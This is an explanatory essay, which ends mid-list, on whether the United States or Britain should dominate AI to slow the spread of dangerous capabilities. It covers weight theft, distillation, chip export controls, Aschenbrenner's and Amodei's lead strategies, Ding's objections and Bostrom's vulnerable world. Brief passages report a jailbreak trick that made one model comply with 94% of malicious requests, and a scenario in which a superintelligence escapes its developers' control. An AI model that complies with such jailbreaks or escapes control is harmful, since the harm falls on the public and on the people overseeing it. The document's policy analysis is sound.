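# Whether the United States or Britain Should Dominate AI to Slow Its Spread, and the Risks of Central Control

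## What AI proliferation is and how the argument for dominance runs

AI proliferation is the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to more states, groups or individuals. These capabilities usually appear first in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies build at great expense. A model that finds software flaws can help a company repair its products or help a criminal break into them, and one that guides a biologist through a difficult procedure can help make a vaccine or a pathogen. The fear of misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause serious harm, grows with the number of people who hold such capabilities.

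One proposed answer to AI proliferation is for a single state to stay far enough ahead to decide how quickly everyone else catches up. Advocates usually mean the United States with its allies, and occasionally Britain. A lead is the number of months a follower needs to match what the leader can do now. Dominance is a lead large enough for its holder to set terms for others. Using dominance to slow the spread of AI would usually require central control, in which one government or a small group decides who may build or use the strongest systems.

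### How a capability spreads

An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers train it by running enormous amounts of data through specialised chips and adjusting the weights until the model performs well. Compute is the computing power, mostly from such chips, used to train a model and later run it. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

A capability can spread without any leak, because training gets cheaper. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, reports that training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The price fell because chips delivered more computation per dollar and better algorithms needed less of it. The leader benefits from the same improvements, so by the time a small company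 reaches one dangerous capability, the leader has probably moved on to a more dangerous one. Heim and Pilz call the time between the leader's discovery of a capability and its reproduction by many others the "critical period".

The length of that interval depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites estimates that better algorithms cut it by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a follower has a hundredth of the leader's compute, never adds more, and learns the same methods. Its delay in years is then the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of the yearly factor, which is a little over four years at the slow rate and a little over one at the fast rate.

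Stealing a model's weights avoids the cost of training. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in many saved checkpoints, so a thief could take them from more than one place.

Distillation copies a model's abilities without access to its weights. A developer puts many questions to someone else's model and trains its own model on the answers. The technique is common and legitimate when the owner agrees. American agencies allege that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, have done it without permission and on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI's advisory on *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), distillation significantly shortens development and lowers its cost.

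Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people can then modify these open-weight models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. They can also remove the models' safety features. The largest models still require expensive hardware and skilled staff, so an amateur who downloads one may be unable to run it. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) locates the misuse risk from frontier open models mainly among well-resourced actors.

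The remaining route is a paid service. Customers send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers, while the weights stay on those computers. The developer can watch for abuse, refuse requests and close accounts. Its control is imperfect because customers can lie about who they are, and distillation usually begins with an account on such a service.

The routes differ most in what anyone can take back afterwards.

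| Route | What the newcomer obtains | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training | Its own model and the skill to make more | No, though others can limit its supply of new chips |
| Theft of weights | A complete copy | No, because nobody can verify that every copy is gone |
| Distillation | A model with some of the original's abilities | No, though the owner can block further questions |
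| Open release | A complete copy, for everyone | No |
| Paid service | Answers to requests | Yes, except for answers already given |

Barnett sorts fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. Five are in the worst class, "almost impossible" to reverse, including progress in algorithms, the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, and the training of such a model, even if its developer keeps it private. Training alone is in this class because a state that deleted the model could not prove to its rivals that it had done so. If Barnett is right, controls have to work before training, so governments cannot wait for proof that a model is dangerous.

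### Why control starts with chips

A government can hope to count and inspect AI chips and the data centres that house them. Chips are physical objects, very few factories can make the best ones, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. By Barnett's figures, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 of these chips. Knowledge and model weights are harder to control this way, because knowledge spreads through papers and people, and weights can be sent as files.

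The United States and its allies hold most of this supply chain. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a leading American AI company, names Nvidia, AMD and Micron in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands, but no British company. The paper also cites an analysis which found that Huawei would produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and gains from limits on them, but a source with less at stake also reports a large American lead. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the American share of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025 at about 75% and China's at 15%.

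The United States pursues this position through export controls, which are legal limits on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a January 2025 rule extended the controls from chips to model weights, but the Commerce Department began to rescind it that May. In January 2026, the department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued by its Bureau of Industry and Security, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips.

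The United States tightened its export controls again in November 2026. Chinese companies had been legally renting restricted chips in data centres outside China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres using these chips now need a licence to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary saw a heightened risk of diversion in those countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

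Chip controls have two weaknesses that licensing cannot fix. They limit training far more than use, because a model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. Distillation also lets a laboratory with fewer chips train its model on the outputs of a model built with more, which is why Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned that it could undercut the chip curbs. Anthropic replies that distillation requires a certain amount of compute, so tighter chip controls would hamper it too.

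### Who leads in December 2026

American companies make the most capable models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American "frontier champions", Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, against a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese laboratories. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek made the majority of the most popular ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. According to Hugging Face's autumn survey, as reported in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), the leading open models match the scores of the best closed ones two to five months later. The "American lead" therefore belongs to private firms, and the American government would need some control over those firms before it could use that lead.

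### The argument in six premises

Laid out in steps, the argument for dominance as a way to slow proliferation runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI will put the means of mass harm within reach of many people.
2. Defences against those harms take time to build.
3. The spread of dangerous capabilities can be delayed.
4. Only a state with a large lead can delay it.
5. To do so, that state needs central control over who has access.
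6. The costs of such control are smaller than the harm it prevents.

Premises 1 to 3 support delaying the spread of AI, but not any particular way of doing so. Premise 4 is the first to involve a dominant state, so a reader can accept the first three and still reject the conclusion.

The essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* supports premise 1, arguing that even human-level assistance from AI could let non-state groups acquire biological, chemical or cyber weapons capable of mass harm. This is still largely a forecast for biology, but the evidence for software is more direct. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which a Chinese open-weight model turned published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. That result also supports premise 2, since the fix existed but had not yet reached users. Supporters of wide access and stronger defences dispute both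 premises. They expect defenders to gain at least as much from the same tools. Heim and Pilz agree that a leader's better models could find weaknesses before weaker models exploit them, but they make an exception for fields such as biotechnology that may be offence-dominant, meaning that attack takes far fewer resources than defence.

People who dispute how much time a lead provides are disputing premise 3. Few people deny that controls cause some delay, but some doubt that a few months, or even a year, would be enough for defenders to do anything useful. The falling cost of running models, as well as training them, strengthens this doubt. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a more than 280-fold fall in the cost of running a model of a fixed standard between November 2022 and October 2024.

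Premise 4 looks like the least secure of the six. Those who propose limits without a dominant state object that several countries share the supply chain that makes it possible to withhold chips, and that a country can use this power without having the best model. Barnett starts from much the same facts about chips but proposes an agreement between the United States and China, in which each brings in its allies and can check on the other. Other critics argue that if a bid for dominance leads China to race harder or to sabotage the leader, the lead may shorten the time it was meant to provide.

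Premise 5 rests on the observation that one careless or ambitious company can undo everyone else's restraint by publishing its weights. The countries and researchers who would lose access object to it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* treats open models as one of the main ways poorer countries can use AI, and argues that restricting them may undermine the safety that restrictions are meant to protect. Washington's restriction on foreign access in June 2026 gives both sides a real case to discuss.

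Premise 6 compares two dangers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a few executives or officials with exclusive access to powerful AI could use it to seize power, and central control creates that kind of access. On the other side, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* concedes that a monopoly would leave the rest of humanity at the mercy of whoever held it. The essay calls this an important but secondary problem because it finds no reasonable alternative if the weapons really favour attack. It considers a monopoly held by the United States and China together, so it does not defend dominance by one state.

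### Three claims that often run together

People who say that America must "win" at AI may mean any of three things. The most modest is that the United States and its allies should stay ahead of China. Anthropic defends this claim and hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It worries mainly about authoritarian governments automating repression, gaining military power and writing the rules. It rejects the idea of a race with a finish line, and it wants American AI to spread widely abroad, which partly conflicts with slowing the spread of AI in general.

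The claim to a monopoly is much stronger. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the reasoning behind it the "dominance doctrine". In their account of the doctrine, AI eventually does most of the work of AI research, so each advance speeds up the next and even a small lead widens until nobody can close it. The leader reaches superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work, and uses it to develop new weapons. It then has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all others, and can forcibly stop every other AI programme. This argument assumes that the leader can keep a superintelligence under its control. A rival school that Amadori and colleagues also describe expects the leader to lose control, with human extinction or permanent disempowerment as the likely result.

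Restricting access to dangerous capabilities is a different aim, because it concerns what a model can do, regardless of which country made it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the tools: better security for model weights, access only for approved users, limits on open release, and models that run only on particular hardware. A single company can apply some of these to its own products, and two rival states could agree to apply all of them.

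Some advocates combine the three into one plan. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness* and wants the United States to build a lead so clearly decisive that China accepts a deal that includes non-proliferation. The lead is a means of restricting access, and the plan works only if Beijing also believes it has lost. Without such a deal, staying ahead of China does little by itself to stop proliferation. Even if the United States were two years ahead, one of its companies could spread a dangerous capability to the whole world by publishing a model's weights.

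## The case for an American-led lead that buys time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to be far enough ahead that it can slow down without being overtaken. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he worries that an authoritarian government will reach superintelligence first, and that whoever gets there will be too rushed to do it safely. He proposes a large American lead to address both risks. Anthropic and its chief executive have since made similar arguments, but they differ from him on how to keep the lead and what to offer everyone else.

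### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research and then improve very quickly, a process he calls an intelligence explosion. The country that went through it first would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers working day and night. If it put them to work on weapons, it could make decades of military progress in a few years.

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead means in battle. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no real advantage in numbers, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks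 a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce a similar mismatch, and that a lead of only months might be enough if progress is fast.

Nuclear weapons, which Iraq lacked, would normally deter such an attack, but Aschenbrenner doubts they would deter a country with superintelligence. Better sensors could find hidden submarines, swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles before launch, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. This is the most speculative part of his case. The coalition had also spent years building its weapons and training people to use them, so the Gulf War is not evidence that a year of AI research would produce twenty years' worth of working equipment. Hacking is a more plausible shortcut because it needs no factories, and Aschenbrenner suggests it could shut down an opponent's armed forces.

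He does not think the United States will keep its lead by default. In 2024 he expected China to make adequate AI chips at two to three times the American cost, build power stations faster than America, and steal the best algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. He thinks a Chinese victory could be permanent, because robots would obey orders that a past dictator's soldiers and police might have refused. He admits that anyone with such power would find it hard not to abuse it, but hopes that America's constitutional tradition would hold.

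Many people who share these fears would rather negotiate a slowdown, an idea Aschenbrenner calls "fanciful". He argues that a government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that falling a few months behind might mean staying behind for good. Each side would be tempted to race ahead in secret, and would suspect the other of doing so. He calls racing ahead like this "breakout" and thinks it would be too easy. The arms control of the 1980s was stable, he argues, because both sides kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by cheating. A side that broke an agreement to hold back from superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage.

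This argument is somewhat weaker if inspectors could see a breakout coming, as Barnett's proposed agreement between the United States and China requires.

Aschenbrenner argues that a two-year lead in AI would give a country time for safety work that a two-month lead would not. Suppose that developers in the middle of an intelligence explosion cannot tell whether their newest system is trustworthy, and need six months to find out. A country two years ahead could take those six months and still lead by a year and a half, but a country only two months ahead would fall four months behind, so it would probably skip the work. Aschenbrenner calls such a pause "cashing in" part of the lead. The leader could also use its lead to move compute from making AI more capable to alignment, the work of making AI do what its developers intend.

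By this measure, the current lead is short. In July 2026, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, estimated it at six to nine months, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). A six-month pause would use up most or all of that. Chhabra added that the lead could have been 12 to 18 months if Chinese companies had not distilled American models.

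The last step is a deal with China and other adversaries, which the United States would offer once it was clearly going to win. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept non-proliferation and safety rules. Aschenbrenner models this on the nuclear bargain, in which countries received help with civilian nuclear power and gave up the bomb. He also hopes the offer would prevent a desperate attack on American AI projects.

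If the United States waits to make the deal until its victory is certain, its rivals will have strong reason to attack before then. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this danger, saying that the incentives for a first strike will be "tremendous", but he says less about what happens after the deal. China would have to rely on an unenforceable promise of non-interference from a country that could, by his own account, destroy China's armed forces without serious losses.

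### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies should hold the lead in AI. He called the plan his "current guess" at the best approach. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, those outside would become isolated, until even the coalition's worst adversaries preferred to stop competing and take the benefits.

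This "entente strategy" is gentler than Aschenbrenner's plan, but it too ends with rivals accepting terms from a superior power. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark reports that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". He considers it fundamentally flawed and against American interests.

Amodei made the link to safety more explicit in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He does not believe anyone can stop AI development, because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped, and nobody could enforce an agreement. But he argues that withholding chips could slow those countries for a few years, giving democracies a buffer they could "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. He makes a partial exception for biological weapons, where he sees some chance of worldwide restraint because even dictators do not want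 bioterrorism.

The plan depends on chips mattering as much as Amodei thinks. He says China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and expects the critical period for AI to fall within those years. Aschenbrenner had predicted that electricity and construction would limit the largest data centres more than chips would. If he was right, export controls would gain little time. So far the evidence favours Amodei. The analysis Anthropic cites projects that Huawei's output will halve as a share of Nvidia's in 2027, to 2%.

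Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out the newest version of the coalition, from June 2026. It compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Members would share chips freely and deny them to adversaries, defend one another, and reject the use of AI for repression. They would remain sovereign. Less democratic countries could join if they were willing to meet the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would join.

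Expanding the coalition works against slowing proliferation, because each new member receives advanced chips and becomes another place where someone could build or misuse a dangerous model. Amodei would rely on common rules to contain that risk. He wants independent testers to check the most powerful models for dangers involving cybersecurity, biology, loss of control and automated AI research, and governments to be able to block a model that fails.

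### Anthropic's two futures for 2028

Anthropic turned these ideas into a lobbying document, *2028*, in May 2026. It came out while President Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating export controls, as The Decoder points out in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* (2026). *2028* describes two possible worlds. In both, AI has become powerful enough to transform the economy and the balance of military power.

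| | The United States acts | The United States does not act |
|---|---|---|
| Models | American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China cannot match those released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030 | Chinese models are a few months behind |
| Chips | The gap in compute widens | Smuggled, rented and licensed American chips make up for China's weak production |
| Foreign markets | Chinese companies compete only in a small group of autocracies | Cheaper Chinese models spread, especially in poorer countries |
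| Cybersecurity | Democracies use AI to close the holes in their networks | China's military gains more access to critical systems in most countries |

Anthropic believes that a lead in compute can grow over time, because a company with more chips can run more experiments, find better algorithms, and build models that do some of the next round of research. It cites a study estimating that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

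Anthropic's argument about safety is close to Aschenbrenner's. It argues that if Chinese laboratories are just behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When the American government's testing centre used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This matters for proliferation because Chinese companies often release their models' weights.

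Anthropic asks policymakers to do three things. The first is to stop China from obtaining chips through smuggling and foreign data centres, and to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. The second is to make unauthorised distillation clearly illegal and to help companies and the government share more information about it. The third is to promote exports of American AI. The first two could slow the spread of frontier capabilities, while the third is meant to win customers from Chinese companies.

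Washington has since granted part of the first request. Its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips also requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their users, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Wang's *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary has wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. It is uncertain how long the stricter policy will last. Trump left to meet Xi Jinping on the day the rule came out, and Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes an administration divided over foreign chip sales.

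Anthropic would profit from all three of its requests, which would hold back its Chinese competitors, protect its models from copying and help it sell abroad. OpenAI and Google would gain in the same way. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it loses customers under the controls. Anthropic's argument may still be right, but the company also supplies some of the evidence for it, including Chhabra's estimate of the lead, so readers have reason to look for confirmation elsewhere.

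Amodei is franker in his own essays than Anthropic is in its paper. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranks the actors most likely to use AI to seize or abuse power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first and democratic governments second, and he also lists AI companies. Neither of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 includes an American government or company that abuses its lead.

### What Washington means by dominance

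The American government has used the word "dominance" more freely than any of these authors. A January 2025 executive order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, released that July, describes a race for global dominance. In its foreword, quoted by Computer Weekly, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance.

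The plan's language resembles Aschenbrenner's, but the plan never treats the lead as time to use for caution. The administration wants American companies to build faster and sell more. It expects the country with the largest AI industry to set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan does include stronger export controls, tests for national security risks and investment in biosecurity, but it also promises to remove regulation and encourages open-weight models.

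Trump's officials moved away from restriction as the main tool. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary on the plan from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Janet Egan contrasts its promotion of American technology abroad with the Biden administration's reliance on chip controls, which had angered allies. Companies propose "full-stack" packages, and the government can support the ones it chooses with loans, guarantees and risk insurance, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* (2025) reports that the packages can include chips, models and applications, and are for countries that join "America's AI Alliance". The administration warned that countries it failed to supply would turn to America's rivals.

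Vivek Chilukuri, another CNAS commentator, sees a tension between announcing a plan for dominance and asking allies to depend on American technology. Foreign governments already worry about relying on American cloud companies, and they have seen Washington use trade as a weapon.

Whether exports speed up proliferation depends on what the United States exports. An American company keeps control of a model when it sells access to it, but gives up that control when it releases the weights. Chips in a foreign data centre fall somewhere in between because, as Amodei warns, the host government could seize the building and run powerful models there. The export programme could be compatible with a slower spread of dangerous capabilities if it favoured paid access, but measuring its success by market share gives officials little reason to favour it.

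Amodei has attacked the idea that selling chips to China helps America win by spreading its technology. In January 2026, the month the Commerce Department eased its policy on selling H200 chips to China, he likened such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Yet in its third request, Anthropic endorses the administration's export programme for the rest of the world. These positions are consistent if the main danger is the Chinese government, but less so if it is misuse of AI by small groups anywhere.

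### Jeffrey Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has studied how major technologies spread through economies and armies. About two weeks after *2028* came out, he attacked it in his newsletter, ChinAI. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026) lists seven assumptions that he considers unfounded.

Ding first objects that the deadline keeps moving. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic now writes about 2028. Ding has heard since 2017 that such AI is two years away. His objection is a little unfair, because Anthropic says only that it expects transformative AI "to have arrived" by 2028, which is consistent with the earlier forecast. But he is right that the argument depends heavily on a short deadline. If AI takes ten years or more to affect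 national power, China has time to build its own chip industry and free itself from future controls, and the controls might then do more harm than good.

His objection about the speed of adoption is more serious. Anthropic says a government could put a new military capability into use in weeks. Ding examined more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they took far longer. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. He expects AI to meet similar obstacles. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, but for a time had to spend every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work.

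The best reply is that AI may break the historical pattern because, unlike electricity, it can help to improve itself. A reader of Ding's newsletter made this point, calling it an "analytical mistake" to give self-improvement so little attention. The research that matters most for self-improvement takes place inside a few companies that are already eager to use AI, so it does not depend on thousands of hospitals, factories and regiments reorganising. Ding's point about Fridays does not settle the matter either, since a team that loses one day in five may still finish sooner. Amodei accepts that adoption takes time but says that businesses are adopting AI much faster than any previous technology.

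In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model, which helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. That is fast, but one software project is far easier to change than an army. Ding's history is therefore much stronger evidence against Aschenbrenner's picture of new weapons transforming warfare within a year or two than against the fear of misuse, because a criminal group can use a model for hacking without anyone else adopting it.

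Ding also denies that China would pull ahead if its models were as good as America's. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that China's armed forces share technology and staff with industry less efficiently than America's do. If he is right, the United States needs a smaller lead in models than Anthropic claims. But this objection does not affect the argument about safety, since a close race could make companies careless whether or not China is good at using the models.

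Ding thinks the choice between the two scenarios is a false one. He considers it a big leap to assume that if China keeps pace in AI, authoritarian repression will take hold around the world, and he compares this to the old belief that the internet would make countries democratic. He also doesn't see two separate national industries, since the American company Perplexity has offered its subscribers a model from China's Moonshot AI. Anthropic could reply that it described the scenarios as illustrations, but they still leave out likely outcomes, such as a large American lead that does nothing to slow proliferation.

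Ding warns that broadly worded rules on distillation could hurt American developers, and he doubts that Anthropic is the right company to complain, given its $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. Neither objection shows that Chinese laboratories could have kept up without distillation. Ding also grants "some validity" to Anthropic's claim that the Communist Party would have had first access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, because Chinese rules may require companies to report software flaws to the government.

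Ding's most direct challenge to the idea of buying time is his doubt that a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites a theoretical model in which more competitors can sometimes reduce the danger. He adds that tighter chip controls would damage cooperation with China on safety. Anthropic believes the opposite, that Beijing will negotiate more seriously when it is well behind.

Even if Anthropic is right about Beijing, a lead over China does not stop American companies from racing one another. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could all be two years ahead of every Chinese laboratory but only weeks apart from each other, and each would still fear losing customers if it paused. Amodei recognises this and wants a common legal framework to govern competition among companies in democracies, but he wrote in January 2026 that American policymakers had largely rejected even his simpler proposals.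 Without such a framework, even if the United States gained all the time Aschenbrenner hopes for, its companies could use that time to develop AI faster.

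## The case for central control over the most dangerous capabilities

Dangerous capabilities would spread even if China had no AI industry. American companies would still compete, some would publish their models' weights, and matching any given model would get cheaper each year. One argument for central control depends only on this spread. If AI makes some weapons cheap and nobody can defend against them, the argument goes, someone powerful has to restrict access to that AI before too many people can build it.

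Felix Choussat, a visiting policy researcher at the Center for AI Safety, made this argument in an October 2025 post, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* He wrote it in two hours to test his ideas, so it is more of a sketch than a finished theory.

### Why control would have to come early

Choussat starts from offence-dominant weapons, which favour the attacker because a defender has to prepare for every kind of attack, while an attacker can choose one the defender has neglected. Releasing two pandemics at once, for example, would cost a terrorist far less than preparing for several would cost a government. Choussat accepts that monitoring and screening might more or less solve the problem of ordinary biological weapons. But he doubts that defenders will find a defence against every future weapon, and a single cheap weapon with no defence would make wide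 access disastrous.

He does not think deterrence would help much either. The threat of retaliation can restrain a handful of governments, but as more people gain the means of mass killing, it becomes more likely that one of them is irrational or wants to die.

The falling cost of training is the reason for acting early, because each year of delay makes enforcement more intrusive and less likely to work. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train. Inspectors can find every data centre of that size by its buildings and power supply. If better algorithms cut the requirement to 1,000 chips, inspectors have to visit ordinary server rooms, and at ten chips they have to search offices and homes.

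A government that acts early has only a few companies to deal with. Pilz, Heim and Brown find in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2025) that the biggest spenders still reach each new capability first, even as costs fall.

American officials have tried and failed to control the spread of a technology before. For decades after the Second World War, intelligence agencies kept strong encryption largely to themselves. Academics published their own encryption methods in the 1970s, personal computers became fast enough to run them, and by 2000 the government had given up most of its export restrictions. Few people regret this, because encryption mainly protects its users, but the same loss of control over a technology that favours attackers would have been a disaster.

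Michael Nielsen (2025), of the Astera Institute, argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is that it would give people more power and make dangerous technologies easier to build. If he is right, even a perfectly obedient AI could be catastrophic if the wrong people used it.

The premise about weapons is open to doubt. One reader replying to Choussat could not imagine a weapon that would let a terrorist cell defeat an army, since bioweapons are slow and drone swarms can stop other drone swarms. But Choussat's argument does not depend on terrorists winning, and the reader accepted that a handful of people could harm even the strongest states.

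### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck.

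His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government could close its physics departments, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the secret. It could confiscate batteries and glass, but people would hide some. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population,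 or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

He describes four ways in which a technology could bring this about.

| Vulnerability | What goes wrong | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, "easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Policing that catches almost every attempt, in every country |
| Type 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful states gain by using their weapons first | An authority that can hold states to an agreement |
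| Type 2b, "worse global warming" | A great many people each do a little harm for their own benefit | Rules that every state has to enforce |
| Type 0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody notices in time | More caution from its developers, if others do not rush in after them |

Misuse of AI by small groups is a Type 1 problem. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to cause mass death would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastating civilisation with a future weapon would take one attacker, ten or many thousands, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers prevents disaster only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one, a range that covers about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the uncertainty spans three to six powers of ten, halving the number helps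 in 5% to 10% of cases.

Bostrom concludes that only much stronger policing and global governance could deal with vulnerabilities of every type. To show how far policing might go, he imagines a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers watch the footage. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, points out that he says only that mass surveillance would be necessary if, for example, a single malicious act could start a pandemic that killed billions. People have often misread him as recommending it.

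Like Choussat, Bostrom worries about timing. A worldwide policing system would take many years to build, but within a week of a new laboratory result being published, a blogger could explain how to turn it into a weapon. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, although he admits even this might make oppression more likely.

Bostrom regards his hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Choussat calls the hypothesis "likely correct" in a later post. The case for control is weaker for anyone who thinks the hypothesis improbable, and Bostrom says its strength as a reason for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to its probability.

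### What central control would consist of

As long as training a frontier model still takes a large data centre, a government can control AI without watching everyone. It could combine several measures, each catching some of what the others miss.

Chip tracking would show where large training runs could take place. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) suggests making the leading chip producers hand over production and sales records. Inspectors would compare the records with the compute that known projects declare, and use satellite images and electricity data to look for hidden sites. These checks could expose a large secret data centre, but probably not a few dozen chips in an office, so they would become less useful as training got cheaper.

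Securing model weights would mean guarding the computers that hold them and vetting the staff who can reach them. Good security would stop most criminals from stealing a model, but keeping out foreign intelligence services is harder. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does not expect companies to manage this before they develop advanced AI. Security also does not stop others from discovering the same methods independently, and a thief who cannot reach the weights may still be able to distil the model.

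Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission for a large training run, and inspectors would check that it kept to the terms. Choussat ranks what they could inspect from the least to the most revealing:

- The hardware shows whether a data centre has the fast networking that large training runs require, without giving away any trade secrets.
- Records of each computing job, including its length and power use, show whether an unapproved run has taken place.
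- Prompts, training data and test scores show what the developer is teaching the model to do.
- Company messages and interviews with staff make a cover-up very difficult.

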